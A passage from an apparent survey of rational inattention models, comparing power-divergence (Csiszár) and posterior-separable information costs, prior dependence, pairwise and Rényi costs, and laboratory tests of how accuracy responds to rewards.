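A lower p raises the cost of pushing the likelihood ratio of a wrong action towards zero, so the decision maker tolerates more mistakes. She also leans more towards the action that looks better beforehand. At p = −1, this tendency leads her to take the risk in the bad state more than a third of the time, and it keeps her accuracy in the good state from falling further. With κ = 2, even p = −1 gives probabilities of 0.840 and 0.687, close to the chi-squared ones.

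### Which actions appear in which states

Under mutual information, the decision maker takes every considered action with positive probability in every state. Ui shows that the power family allows two other patterns. Which pattern arises depends on how the generator behaves at its two ends, where an action is much less likely or much more likely than under m.

| Power | φ(0) | Slope of φ at zero | Slope of φ at infinity |
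|---|---|---|---|
| p above 1 | 1/p | −1/(p − 1) | infinite |
| p = 1 | 1 | −infinity | infinite |
| p between 0 and 1 | 1/p | −infinity | 1/(1 − p) |
| p at or below 0 | infinite | −infinity | 1/(1 − p) |

**p above 1.** A firm whose marginal cost starts at −1/(p − 1) sells nothing once the price is that low. In the same way, the decision maker drops action a in state θ if

a(θ) ≤ ℓ(θ) − κ/(p − 1).

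The cutoff depends on the state, so the decision maker can use an action in one state and never use it in another. The cutoff is ℓ(θ) − κ under chi-squared, and it tends to minus infinity as p falls towards 1.

When the employer's three interchangeable applicants are worth 2, 1 and 0 and κ = 1, ℓ is 1 and the third applicant is exactly at the cutoff. The chi-squared probabilities are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, compared with 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 under logit. If the third applicant is instead worth 2, the chi-squared probabilities become 4/9, 1/9 and 4/9. The odds between the first two applicants rise from 2 to 4, although neither one's value has changed. Under the double exponential cost, the same change made these odds fall.

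A modeller who wants a nearly linear rule without zero likelihood ratios can use a weighted average of a power conjugate and the Kullback–Leibler conjugate, as Bloedel and colleagues do. If Kullback–Leibler has a weight of one tenth and chi-squared has the rest, an action with a price of −2 has a likelihood ratio of 0.014 instead of the 0 it has under chi-squared alone.

**When 0 < p ≤ 1**, the slope at zero is minus infinity, so she takes every action in m with some probability in every state, however bad the action is there. Any action she takes in some state is also in m, because a power mean with positive p is positive whenever one of its entries is. The set of actions is therefore the same in all states, as it is under mutual information.

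When p is at or below 0, φ(0) is infinite. Leaving out an action in m in even one state would cost an infinite amount, so the decision maker uses every such action in every state. She can also use actions outside m. Whenever p is below 1, marginal cost never exceeds 1/(1 − p), so she can give probability to an outside action at a flat price of κ/(1 − p) per unit. That price would be infinite under Kullback–Leibler or chi-squared.

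All outside actions have the same flat price, so the only outside action she might use in a given state is the one with the highest payoff there. She uses it only if its payoff equals ℓ(θ) + κ/(1 − p), which is more than the payoff of any action in m. She therefore uses a common set of actions in every state, and adds other actions only in states where they are best. If two outside actions tie for best, she can split the probability between them in any way.

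This option to take actions outside m exists for every p below 1, but when p is between 0 and 1 she never leaves a useful action outside m. Moving weight ε onto the action lowers her cost by an amount of order ε^(1 − p) in the states where she takes it, and raises it by only order ε elsewhere. At p = 0 the reduction is of order ε log(1/ε), which is still larger than the increase. So although reverse Kullback–Leibler puts a finite cost on experiments such as the lenient test, using one is never optimal. When p is negative, the reduction and the increase are both of order ε, and either can be larger. Negative powers deserve attention because Ui estimates p at about −1.1 from one set of laboratory data.

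### Three treatments under three divergences

A doctor must choose among rest, drug B and drug C. The patient has a virus with probability 1/2, bacterial strain B with probability 1/4, or bacterial strain C with probability 1/4. Each drug works best against the strain with the same letter, helps somewhat against the other strain, and harms a patient who has the virus.

| | Strain B | Strain C | Virus |
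|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drug B | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| Drug C | 1 | 2 | −3 |

The drugs mirror each other, so it is enough to look at strain B and the virus. With κ = 1, the solutions are:

| p | m (rest, drug B, drug C) | Choices with strain B | Choices with the virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.540, 0.230, 0.230 | 0.167, 0.531, 0.301 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0.597, 0.201, 0.201 | 0.227, 0.565, 0.208 | 0.968, 0.016, 0.016 |
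| −1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

At p = 1, the doctor makes every possible mistake some of the time, and gives one of the drugs to about 3 percent of patients with the virus. At p = 2, the doctor never gives these patients a drug, because either drug has a payoff of −3, which is below the cutoff of −1.85 (one unit below ℓ = −0.85). With strain B, the cutoff is −0.31, so the doctor still sometimes prescribes rest, which has a payoff of 0.

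The solution at p = −1 can be found by hand. Suppose m puts all its weight on rest. If the patient has strain B and the doctor gives drug B with probability x, the benefit is 2x and the cost is x/(2(1 − x)). The marginal cost, 1/(2(1 − x)²), starts at the flat price of 1/2 and rises with x because the probability of rest falls further below its value under m. It equals the marginal benefit of 2 at x = 1/2, so the doctor gives drug B half the time. With the virus, both drugs are worse than rest, so the doctor always prescribes rest.

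Ui's second condition confirms that m should contain only rest. When p is negative, the average of r^p must be lowest for the actions in m, and it is 1.5 for rest and 1.68 for either drug. Adding a drug to m would lower the cost of prescribing it for bacteria, but would also force the doctor to give it to some patients with the virus, and that harm outweighs the saving.

Against strain B, drug C has a payoff of 1 and rest has a payoff of 0, yet the doctor prescribes rest half the time and never prescribes drug C. Drugs B and C are both outside m and have the same constant marginal cost, but drug B's payoff is 1 higher, so the doctor has no reason to use drug C. Rest is in m, so giving it up completely would have an infinite cost, and the doctor keeps some probability on it even though both drugs have higher payoffs. Ui proves that costs of a similar power form defined on posteriors cannot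 produce this pattern.

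## Costs defined on beliefs and other uses of divergences

Most research on rational inattention beyond mutual information assigns a cost to each belief that an experiment produces, rather than using Csiszár costs.

### A price for every posterior

Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2022), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, introduced the class of *posterior-separable* costs, which have the form

C(P, π) = Σ_s P_π(s) H(p_s).

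Here P_π(s) is the overall probability of signal s, p_s is the posterior after it, and H is a nonnegative convex function of beliefs that equals zero at the prior. The experiment's cost is the average of H(p_s) over signals, weighted by P_π(s). For example, the balanced test leaves the decision maker with a belief of 3/4 or 1/4 in the good state, equally often, so it costs ½H(3/4) + ½H(1/4). Because H is convex, an experiment that spreads beliefs further apart never costs less.

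Many applications start from a measure of uncertainty, a concave function of beliefs, and set the cost equal to the expected fall in uncertainty. If the same measure applies at every prior, the cost is *uniformly posterior-separable*. Shannon's entropy is one such measure and gives mutual information. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013), in *Costly Persuasion*, suggest *residual variance*, Σ p(θ)(1 − p(θ)), as an intuitive alternative. Both belong to the family of Tsallis entropies,

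(1 − Σ_θ p(θ)^q)/(q − 1),

which equals residual variance at q = 2 and tends to Shannon's entropy as q approaches 1.

These costs are closely related to the power divergences. When all states are equally likely, the Tsallis cost is proportional to what Csiszár information with p = q would be if its reference distribution were the average P_π instead of the f-mean. The table compares the two for equally likely states, with the Tsallis cost at q = 1/2 multiplied by √2 to put them on the same scale.

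| Experiment | Residual variance (q = 2) | Chi-squared | Shannon, same as Kullback–Leibler | Tsallis (q = 1/2) | Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.131 | 0.136 | 0.136 |
| Lenient test | 0.167 | 0.155 | 0.216 | 0.336 | 0.304 |
| Full revelation | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 1.172 | 1.172 |

Each Tsallis cost differs from its Csiszár counterpart only for the lenient test, because that is the only one of the three tests whose f-mean can differ from the average.

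### A generator that is infinite off one plane

A posterior-separable cost has no reference distribution to minimise over, yet Bloedel and colleagues show that every such cost is an f-information. For a list of likelihood ratios y, one per state, they set

f(y) = H(πy) if Σ_θ π(θ) y(θ) = 1, and f(y) = ∞ otherwise,

where πy multiplies each ratio by the prior probability of its state. The divergence is finite only if every signal satisfies Σ_θ π(θ) P(s | θ)/m(s) = 1, which means that m(s) = P_π(s). The minimisation therefore has only one candidate. At that candidate each ratio is a posterior probability divided by a prior probability, so πy is the posterior itself and the f-information is the average of H(p_s).

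With two equally likely states, the condition confines the ratios to the line y(good) + y(bad) = 2. With three states it confines them to a plane in three-dimensional space. The measures of uncertainty above differ only in the height of the generator over this plane:

| Measure of uncertainty | f(y) on the plane |
|---|---|
| Shannon | Σ π(θ) y(θ) log y(θ) |
| Residual variance | Σ π(θ)² (y(θ) − 1)² |
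| Tsallis | q Σ π(θ)^q φ_q(y(θ)) |

In the last row, φ_q is the power-family generator with p = q.

The theorem on conjugates requires f to grow faster than any straight line. A generator of this kind always does, because raising any ratio without lowering another leaves the plane. The theorem therefore covers the Tsallis cost with q = 1/2, but not the Hellinger cost built from the same φ.

Mutual information has two generators. The Kullback–Leibler generator is finite everywhere, and the other is infinite off the plane. They give the same cost because, by Topsøe's identity, no reference distribution gives a lower cost than the average distribution.

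### Marginal cost and its inverse

The usual way to solve a problem with a posterior-separable cost is to draw the net payoff at each belief,

N(p) = max over a of Σ_θ p(θ) a(θ) − H(p).

The decision maker wants posteriors that average to the prior and give the highest average of N. The best she can do is the *concavification* of N at the prior, the value there of the smallest concave function above N. A single tangent plane touches N at every posterior she uses. If ℓ(θ) is the height of that tangent plane at the belief that θ is certain, each considered action a satisfies

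a(θ) − ℓ(θ) = slope of H at p_a with respect to p(θ), plus a constant common to all states.

This condition gives the posterior p_a only implicitly, and the conjugate inverts it, as it did for Csiszár costs. With H*(z) for the largest value over beliefs p of Σ z(θ)p(θ) − H(p), Bloedel and colleagues obtain

p_a = slope of H* at a − ℓ.

Residual variance shows the difference. With cost scale κ, the first condition states that 2κ(p_a(θ) − π(θ)) equals a(θ) − ℓ(θ) plus a constant. Solving it under the constraint that probabilities sum to one gives

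p_a(θ) = π(θ) + (z(θ) − z̄)/2κ, where z = a − ℓ and z̄ is the simple average of z across states.

This holds as long as no probability is negative. Payoff differences therefore determine the *difference* between the posteriors at which she takes two actions, while under Shannon's entropy they determine the *ratio*. In the running example with κ = 2, she assigns probability 0.557 to the good state when she takes the risk and 0.332 when she does not, almost the same as the 0.556 and 0.337 under mutual information. At κ = 0.5 the formula would give a slightly negative probability after the safe action, so she plays safe only when she is certain the state is bad, and she takes the risk in 12 percent of bad states.

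For a posterior-separable cost, adding the same amount to z in every state raises H* by that amount and does not change the posterior. Bloedel and colleagues show that, among f-informations, only posterior-separable costs have this property. The corresponding property of Csiszár information is that its conjugate is a sum of separate terms, one for each state.

### How many actions she needs

With n states, a belief has n − 1 free coordinates, because its probabilities sum to one. The prior is an average of the posteriors at which the tangent plane touches N. By Carathéodory's theorem, an average of points in n − 1 dimensions is also an average of at most n of those points. So under any posterior-separable cost, the decision maker can reach her best payoff with at most n actions, however many are available.

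The same picture works for every f-information whose generator grows faster than linearly, once likelihood ratios take the place of beliefs. Here is a derivation from the definition. With y_a(θ) = P(a | θ)/m(a) as before, her net payoff is

Σ_a m(a) [Σ_θ π(θ) a(θ) y_a(θ) − f(y_a)].

The sum covers every action she takes, since fast growth of f rules out actions to which m gives no weight. Her probabilities sum to one in every state only if the vectors y_a, weighted by m, average to (1, …, 1). Conversely, any weights and non-negative vectors with that average define a choice rule. Now let

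N(y) = max over a of Σ_θ π(θ) a(θ) y(θ) − f(y).

To choose an optimal experiment, the decision maker chooses vectors that average to (1, …, 1) so that the average of N is as high as possible. Her best net payoff is therefore the value of the concavification of N at (1, …, 1). If two of the vectors lead to the same action, she can merge them without lowering her net payoff, because f is convex.

A vector of likelihood ratios has n free coordinates, one more than a belief, so Carathéodory's theorem allows up to n + 1 actions. For a posterior-separable cost, N is minus infinity off the plane, so all the vectors lie in the plane, which removes the extra dimension and lowers the bound to n. Bloedel and colleagues prove both bounds by counting linear equations, and note that the n + 1 bound can be used to test f-information as a whole.

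A small problem shows that she may need the extra action. Two states are equally likely. A bet on either state pays 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and a safe action pays 0.25. Under chi-squared with κ = 2, the quadratic program of the previous section has this solution:

| Action | m | Ratio in state 1 | Ratio in state 2 | Sum of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on state 1 | 1/4 | 1.4375 | 0.4375 | 1.875 |
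| Safe action | 1/2 | 1.0625 | 1.0625 | 2.125 |
| Bet on state 2 | 1/4 | 0.4375 | 1.4375 | 1.875 |

The three vectors form a triangle with (1, 1) inside it, so no two of them average to (1, 1). She earns 0.2539 using all three actions, but at most 0.2502 using only two. No posterior-separable cost would make all three actions strictly necessary here.

She also responds differently to the price of information, κ, under the two kinds of cost. Under mutual information, she switches abruptly from using only the bets to using only the safe action when κ rises past about 1.92. Under chi-squared, she moves gradually from the bets to the safe action as κ rises from 1.875 to 2.125.

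### Where the two families meet

Mutual information is both a Csiszár cost and a posterior-separable cost, and Bloedel and colleagues prove that it is essentially the only cost that is both. They assume at least three states and a generator φ with three continuous derivatives, positive curvature, and a slope that tends to minus infinity at zero. Under these assumptions, if for every decision problem some posterior-separable cost makes the same predictions as the Csiszár cost, then the Csiszár cost is a multiple of mutual information. The posterior-separable cost may differ from problem to problem. Their proof constructs problems in which the decision maker needs more than n actions.

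The geometry suggests why the exponential is special. By the support condition, all actions in m have the same score, Σ_θ π(θ) φ*(s_a(θ)), where s_a(θ) is the price of action a in state θ. The prior-weighted sum of an action's ratios, Σ_θ π(θ) (φ*)'(s_a(θ)), determines which of many parallel planes the vector y_a lies in. The Kullback–Leibler conjugate is e^s − 1, so its slope equals the conjugate plus one. Actions with equal scores therefore have equal sums, and their vectors all lie in one plane. That plane contains the vectors' average, (1, …, 1), so it is the plane of the posterior-separable costs.

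Up to scale, only an exponential has a slope that rises linearly with its value. With any other conjugate, two actions can have the same score and lie in different planes, as the bets and the safe action do. The theorem does not cover chi-squared, because its slope at zero is finite, but the betting problem shows that chi-squared differs from the posterior-separable costs with only two states.

Which family to use depends on the application. Problems with Csiszár costs are usually easier to solve, but these costs treat all states alike apart from their prior probabilities. A posterior-separable cost can make some states harder to tell apart than others, as nested and neighbourhood costs do.

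### Should a trial cost less when the answer is nearly known?

Under a uniformly posterior-separable cost, the cost of an experiment generally depends on the decision maker's prior. With mutual information, for example, the balanced test costs 0.131 when the two states are equally likely, 0.049 when the prior probability of the good state is 0.9, and 0.005 when it is 0.99.

This suits Sims's purpose, because a report that is unlikely to change her mind takes little effort to absorb, but it suits a drug trial much less well. Gentzkow and Kamenica argue that if the cost represents the resources needed to run a trial, it should not depend on what anyone knew beforehand. They add that the prior can determine which of two experiments costs more. For example, in the mirror image of the lenient test, a bad state always fails and a good state passes half the time. At a prior of 0.9, the lenient test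 costs 0.129 and its mirror image costs 0.064. At a prior of 0.1, the costs are reversed.

Their remedy is to measure the fall in uncertainty from a fixed reference belief π*, whatever the actual prior π. The cost can still be written in terms of the actual posteriors p, but the conversion requires a weight, Σ_θ π*(θ) p(θ)/π(θ), because a signal's probability can differ between π* and π. The formula in Gentzkow and Kamenica's December 2013 draft omits this weight. With a prior of 0.3 and an even reference belief, it gives the lenient test a cost of 0.279 instead of the correct 0.216.

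Denti and colleagues propose the same remedy and show that a logit formula still holds under it. The decision maker behaves as if her payoff in state θ were a(θ)π(θ)/π*(θ), and m becomes the average of her choice probabilities under π*.

They also show that the issue has practical consequences in games, where the prior is a belief about what another player will do. In an example from Doron Ravid's work on bargaining, a seller offers a good at some price, and a buyer who values it at v incurs an entropy cost to learn the offer. Suppose she is certain that the price will be t, which is at most v. No signal can change a belief held with certainty, so every experiment has zero cost, including one that would detect any other price. She can therefore accept t and reject everything else at no cost. The seller's best reply is to offer t, so every price t up to v is an equilibrium.

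Ravid removed most of these equilibria by requiring the buyer's plan to remain a best reply when the seller makes small mistakes. If the cost depends only on the experiment, the free threat disappears, and Denti and colleagues obtain sharp predictions without such a refinement.

Bloedel and Zhong (2020), in *The Cost of Optimally Acquired Information*, reply that the case against prior dependence assumes people acquire information all at once. A drug company can run one large trial, or run a series of small ones and use early results to decide whether to continue. The cheapest plan is usually sequential, and its expected cost depends on the prior even if each small trial has a fixed price.

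Suppose the decision maker draws results from the balanced test one at a time. She stops and reports "good" once passes outnumber fails by one, or "bad" once fails outnumber passes by three. This plan is itself an experiment, which reports "good" with probability 0.975 in the good state and 0.325 in the bad one. It takes 1.8 draws on average in the good state and 3.4 in the bad one, so the number of draws she expects to make depends on how likely she thinks each state is.

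| Prior probability of the good state | Expected number of draws | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.24 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 2.60 | 0.274 |
| 0.9 | 1.96 | 0.134 |
| 0.99 | 1.82 | 0.018 |

Both columns vary with the prior. Mutual information falls towards zero as she becomes certain of either state, while the number of draws never falls below 1.8. Denti and colleagues accept that a cost may depend on the prior, and ask only that something constrain how it does. They show that if the cost of each step does not depend on beliefs, no sequence of steps can generate mutual information or any other bounded uniformly posterior-separable cost.

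Bloedel and Zhong's results support this. Under regularity conditions, they find that only one uniformly posterior-separable cost can arise when the price of each step does not depend on beliefs. It exists only with two states, and it is proportional to the expected number of draws in an example like the one above. They recommend a generalisation of it, *total information*, for the cost of producing information, and keep mutual information for the cost of processing it. So a drug trial does not support using an entropy cost, even when the company can stop the trial early.

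### Comparing the states in pairs

In this example, the average number of draws in each state equals the whole plan's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the other state divided by that of a single draw. This gives 0.989/0.549, or 1.8 draws, in the good state and 1.868/0.549, or 3.4 draws, in the bad state.

Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2019), in *The Cost of Information*, build a cost directly from such divergences. They start from the idea that information has a constant marginal cost, and impose four axioms:

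1. Two experiments that dominate each other in the Blackwell order cost the same.
2. Running two independent experiments costs the sum of their separate costs.
3. An experiment that produces its signal with probability α, and otherwise nothing, costs α times as much as one that always produces it.
4. The cost is continuous, in a technical sense.

These axioms hold only for costs of the form

C(P) = Σ_{i,j} β_ij D_KL(P(· | i) ‖ P(· | j)),

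with one non-negative weight β_ij for each ordered pair of states. The weight is the marginal cost of producing evidence for i over j when i is true, so a modeller can make some mistakes more expensive to avoid than others. If the states are numbers, such as future interest rates, two further axioms lead to β_ij = κ/(i − j)², which makes nearby states harder to distinguish.

The second axiom suits a firm that telephones its customers, since calling 100 customers costs ten times as much as calling ten. Mutual information violates it. At equal priors, one draw of the balanced test costs 0.131 and two draws cost 0.230, so the second draw adds only 0.099. The pairwise cost with both weights equal to 1 doubles, from 1.099 for one draw to 2.197 for two. Pomatto and colleagues intend their cost to describe the production of information, such as a newspaper's expense in gathering the news, and not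 the reader's effort.

Each term compares two states directly, so the cost needs no reference distribution. It does not need a prior either. If there is one, the cost equals the expected change in

F(p) = Σ_{i,j} β_ij (p(i)/π(i)) log(p(i)/p(j)),

which makes it posterior-separable. It is not uniformly so, because F contains the prior. The function changes with π in just the way that keeps the price of each experiment fixed.

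The cost has two drawbacks. First, with positive weights, it is infinite for any experiment that can rule out a state, as a fail on the lenient test does, and Pomatto and colleagues leave such experiments out of their analysis. Second, the decision maker can sometimes pay less than the stated price by learning in steps. With both weights equal to 1, the experiment in the table costs 2.86 if she buys it whole. If she builds it from single draws at 1.099 each, she pays an average of 2.86 at a prior of 0.5, but only 2.15 at a prior of 0.9. This illustrates Bloedel and Zhong's objection that what she pays depends on what she believes once she can learn in steps.

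### Discounts for balanced information

Constant marginal cost is a natural benchmark, but most theories of production allow marginal costs to rise. Bordoli and Iijima (2025), in *Convex Cost of Information via Statistical Divergence*, allow this for information by weakening the axioms of Pomatto and colleagues. They still require k independent copies of an experiment to cost k times as much as one. Two different experiments, however, may cost less together than separately, because together they give more balanced information. Choosing between two experiments at random may also cost less than the average of their costs, provided the decision maker knows which one was chosen.

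The costs that satisfy these conditions, and respect the Blackwell order, are built from *Rényi divergences*. For two states i and j, these are

R_t(P_i ‖ P_j) = (1/(t − 1)) log Σ_s P(s | i)^t P(s | j)^(1−t),

with t at least 1/2 and below 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the limit as t approaches 1. For more states, Bordoli and Iijima replace the product of two powers with a product over all states. In the general form, the cost of an experiment is the highest value over a set of weighted combinations of such divergences.

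With t = 1/2, a test that is right 99 percent of the time in both states has a Rényi cost of 3.23. If the test works only half the time and otherwise shows nothing, the cost is 1.02, well below half of 3.23. The pairwise Kullback–Leibler cost would fall by exactly half. The Rényi formula also gives the lenient test a finite cost of 0.693, although Bordoli and Iijima's theorems exclude experiments that rule out a state.

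Their work was motivated partly by the bound on the number of actions, which some laboratory subjects exceed by using three actions in problems with two states. A Rényi cost allows this because it is a convex function of a posterior-separable cost. At t = 1/2 it equals −2 log(1 − K), where K = 1 − Σ_s √(P(s | i)P(s | j)) is posterior-separable. The price of an extra unit of K therefore rises as the decision maker acquires more information. In the betting problem, if the price of a posterior-separable cost is fixed, she is indifferent between the bets and the safe action at only one price. If the price rises with K, it can reach that level when she bets only some of the time, and using all three actions is then strictly best.

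If the combinations include only Kullback–Leibler divergences, the result is a *Max-KL* cost, the highest of several pairwise costs. Li and Liu (2026), in *Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling*, show how some of these costs arise from ordinary sampling. A producer draws from a source experiment E at a price c per draw, may stop at any time, and must deliver many independent copies of another experiment, Q. As the number of copies grows, the expected cost per copy tends to

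c Σ_i π(i) max over j ≠ i of [D_KL(Q_i ‖ Q_j)/D_KL(E_i ‖ E_j)].

In state i, the producer needs enough evidence against every other state, so the state that takes the most draws to rule out determines the cost. With two states, there is only one alternative to rule out, and the formula becomes a weighted sum of the two divergences, as in the pairwise cost.

With three states, producing two experiments together can cost less than producing them separately. Suppose that in state 1 each draw supplies one unit of evidence against state 2 and one against state 3. The first experiment requires two units against state 2 and one against state 3, and the second requires one and two. Each takes two draws on its own, so producing them separately takes four. Together they require three units against each state, which three draws supply, because evidence left over from one experiment counts towards the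 other.

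## How accuracy responds to rewards, in theory and in the laboratory

Information costs are hard to observe, but an experimenter can pay people to name the true state, record how often they succeed, and repeat the task for a larger reward. Each cost function implies a different curve relating accuracy to reward, and laboratory subjects' accuracy does not follow the curve implied by mutual information.

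### The identification task

In what Bloedel and colleagues call an *identification task*, n states are equally likely and the decision maker chooses one of n bets. In each state, a share γ of the bets pays w and the others pay nothing. This share is 1/n if each bet is on a single state and (n − 1)/n if each bet is against a single state. A random guess wins with probability γ, so a higher γ means an easier task.

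The bets are interchangeable under the prior, so the reference distribution m gives each the same weight. Let ρ be her accuracy, the probability that her bet wins. The winning bets together have weight γ under m, so each has a likelihood ratio of ρ/γ, and each losing bet has a ratio of (1 − ρ)/(1 − γ). Under a Csiszár cost, marginal cost equals price for both kinds of bet:

κ φ'(ρ/γ) = w − ℓ and κ φ'((1 − ρ)/(1 − γ)) = −ℓ.

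Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the multiplier:

w/κ = φ'(ρ/γ) − φ'((1 − ρ)/(1 − γ)).

The right side is zero at ρ = γ and rises with ρ, so a larger reward raises accuracy until she makes no mistakes. With two states, the chi-squared cost gives the straight line ρ = 1/2 + w/(4κ) until ρ reaches 1, and the Kullback–Leibler cost gives the logistic curve ρ = 1/(1 + e^(−w/κ)). The table shows accuracy in the two-state task at three rewards.

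| Divergence | p | w = κ | w = 2κ | w = 10κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 2 | 0.750 | 1 | 1 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 | above 0.999 |
| Hellinger | 1/2 | 0.719 | 0.841 | 0.985 |
| Reverse Kullback–Leibler | 0 | 0.707 | 0.809 | 0.952 |
| Power divergence | −1 | 0.686 | 0.762 | 0.889 |

The divergences differ most at high rewards. Ui shows that for p above 1, mistakes stop once the reward w reaches κn^(p−1)/(p − 1). At p = 1 the error probability falls exponentially with the reward, and for p below 1 it falls only like (w/κ)^(−1/(1−p)). To halve the error probability of a subject who already makes few mistakes, the experimenter must add 0.69κ to the reward under Kullback–Leibler (p = 1), double the reward under reverse Kullback–Leibler (p = 0), and quadruple it at p = −1.

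### Small rewards and the Arrow–Pratt coefficient

For small rewards the curves nearly coincide. To see why, and to measure how they separate later, Bloedel and colleagues borrow a tool from the theory of risk. The *Arrow–Pratt coefficient* of a utility function is the ratio of its second derivative to its first, with the sign changed, and measures aversion to risk. Applied to the conjugate, without the change of sign, the ratio is

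R(s) = (φ*)''(s)/(φ*)'(s),

which measures how convex φ* is at the price s. Since the odds of winning are proportional to (φ*)'((w − ℓ)/κ) divided by (φ*)'(−ℓ/κ), and R is the rate at which the logarithm of (φ*)' grows,

log(ρ/(1 − ρ)) = log(γ/(1 − γ)) + (1/κ) ∫₀^w R((t − ℓ)/κ) dt.

When w is small, the integral is about w R(0), and R(0) = 1/φ''(1). The generators here all have φ''(1) = 1, so a small reward raises the log odds by about w/κ whichever generator applies. An experiment with low stakes can therefore estimate κ but nothing else about the cost. At larger stakes, the effect also depends on R away from zero. In the power family, R(s) = 1/(1 + (p − 1)s), which is constant only for Kullback–Leibler.

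An experimenter could still learn R at other prices while keeping the reward small, by adding the task as a side bet to a larger main problem. Bloedel and colleagues show that if the two problems have independent states and their payoffs add up, the small reward raises the log odds of winning the side bet by w/κ times R. Here R is evaluated at the price of the action the subject takes in the main problem. The main problem has the same role as initial wealth in the theory of risk.

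With risky and safe actions at κ = 0.5 under the double exponential cost, a small side reward w raises the decision maker's log odds by 2.24w when she takes the risk in the good state, but by only 1.59w when she takes it in the bad state. Her side bets therefore succeed more often when her main decision is right. Under the mutual information cost, the increase is 2w in both cases, so a link between success in the side bets and success in the main decision would be evidence against that cost.

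### Concave and S-shaped curves

If the curve of accuracy against reward is concave, each extra unit of reward raises accuracy by less than the one before. Bloedel and colleagues prove that the curve is concave at every level of difficulty if and only if φ'' falls until the likelihood ratio reaches 1 and rises afterwards. Marginal cost then climbs faster the further the decision maker moves from a ratio of 1, in either direction. One example is the sum of the reverse Kullback–Leibler generator and twice the power generator with p = 3, for which φ''(t) = 1/t² + 2t is lowest at t = 1.

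The Kullback–Leibler generator has φ''(t) = 1/t, which keeps falling beyond t = 1, so accuracy is not always concave in the reward. With ten states, the curve is convex until accuracy reaches one half, at a reward of 2.2κ, and concave after that. With two states, accuracy is already one half at zero reward, so the curve is concave throughout.

A curve is *S-shaped* if it is convex first and concave later. A sufficient condition for the curve to be S-shaped at every difficulty is that the *prudence index* of the conjugate, (φ*)'''/(φ*)'', never rises with the price. Economists also use this index to study precautionary saving. For Kullback–Leibler the index is always 1, so the condition holds.

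The condition is not necessary. Reverse Kullback–Leibler has a rising index, but its curve with ten states still switches from convex to concave, at an accuracy of 0.32. For the power divergence with p = −1, the switch is at 0.25. With more than two states and one winning bet, the curve for a power divergence starts convex if p is below 2 and concave if p is above 2.

### Why the task must vary in difficulty

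Chi-squared and the power divergence with p = 3 give the same accuracy curve in the two-state task, so they cannot be distinguished with any amount of two-state data. The marginal cost φ'(t) is t − 1 for chi-squared and (t² − 1)/2 for p = 3, and both lead to w/κ = 4ρ − 2. With four states, accuracy at w = κ is 0.438 under chi-squared and 0.405 under p = 3, and mistakes stop at rewards of 4κ and 8κ, respectively.

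The failure follows from the equation for w. A two-state experiment identifies only the difference between marginal cost at ratios of 2ρ and 2(1 − ρ), and many generators share the same differences. Bloedel and colleagues find that at any fixed γ, every continuous curve that rises from γ towards 1 is consistent with infinitely many Csiszár costs.

Varying γ as well as w solves the problem. When she bets on one of many states, the losing bets have almost all the weight, so their ratio stays near 1 and ℓ stays near 0. The winning ratio, nρ, then approaches (φ*)'(w/κ). When she bets against one of many states, the losing ratio, n(1 − ρ), approaches (φ*)'(−w/κ). Together, the two kinds of bet give the slope of the conjugate at every price, which determines the generator.

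Such data would also test Csiszár information itself. The winning ratio and the losing ratio enter the equation for w through separate terms, so raising the winning ratio from, say, 1.2 to 1.5 must require the same extra reward at every losing ratio. The experiments that have estimated information costs from identification tasks kept γ fixed, so this prediction remains untested.

### Forty-nine red balls or fifty-one

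Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, ran one of these experiments at Columbia University. Each of 52 subjects saw screens of 100 balls, of which 49 or 51 were red, with equal probability. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, and each point added one percentage point to the chance of winning $40. Paying in chances rather than dollars makes utility proportional to the reward if subjects maximise expected utility.

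Subjects answered 50 times at each reward. They had no time limit and could count the balls, which a few did. They could not go home early by rushing, because all subjects stayed until the last one had finished.

Before fitting any formula, Dean and Neligh checked whether some information cost could explain the choices. In this task, a cost can explain them only if subjects choose each answer more often when it is right than when it is wrong, and their accuracy does not fall as the reward rises. 81 percent of subjects showed no significant violation of either condition.

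Accuracy rose with the reward, but not by much. The last column below gives the value of κ, in points, at which mutual information would produce the accuracy in that row.

| Reward (points) | Average accuracy | κ implied by mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 7 |
| 40 | 0.71 | 45 |
| 70 | 0.725 | 72 |
| 95 | 0.75 | 86 |

The model treats κ as a constant, but to fit the data it has to grow about twelvefold. If it stayed at 7, subjects would be right 99.7 percent of the time for 40 points. Sims's original version, with a fixed limit on mutual information, doesn't allow accuracy to rise with the reward at all, but the difference in accuracy between 5 and 95 points is highly significant.

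Averages can mislead when people differ, so Dean and Neligh repeated the test for each subject and each pair of rewards. In 66 of 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than mutual information predicts, and in 8 it rose faster. The pattern held when they dropped the subjects whose choices no cost could explain. In the published version, Dean and Neligh (2023) conclude that a more flexible generalisation of the Shannon cost fits best.

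### One curvature or many cost scales

In this experiment, some subjects were close to chance at every reward, others were nearly perfect even for 5 points, and others worked harder when the reward was higher. Ui fits the power family to the same choices and finds that the estimate of p depends heavily on how the model treats these differences between subjects.

If each subject has her own κ but all share one p, the best estimate is p ≈ −1.1, or α ≈ 3.2 in Ui's notation. Values between about −1.9 and −0.6 are consistent with the data at the 5 percent level. This range excludes reverse Kullback–Leibler, and mutual information fits far worse. Three subjects made no mistakes and nine did no better than guessing, so only the other forty affect the estimate.

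If someone is right 60 percent of the time for a reward of 5 points, the estimate p = −1.1 predicts that they will be right 87 percent of the time for 95 points, while mutual information predicts 99.95 percent.

When Ui forces all subjects to share one κ as well, the estimate moves to α ≈ 24, or p ≈ −11.5. Dean and Neligh's estimate from average choice frequencies converts to nearly the same number. At that value, multiplying a reward by 19 removes only about a fifth of the mistakes.

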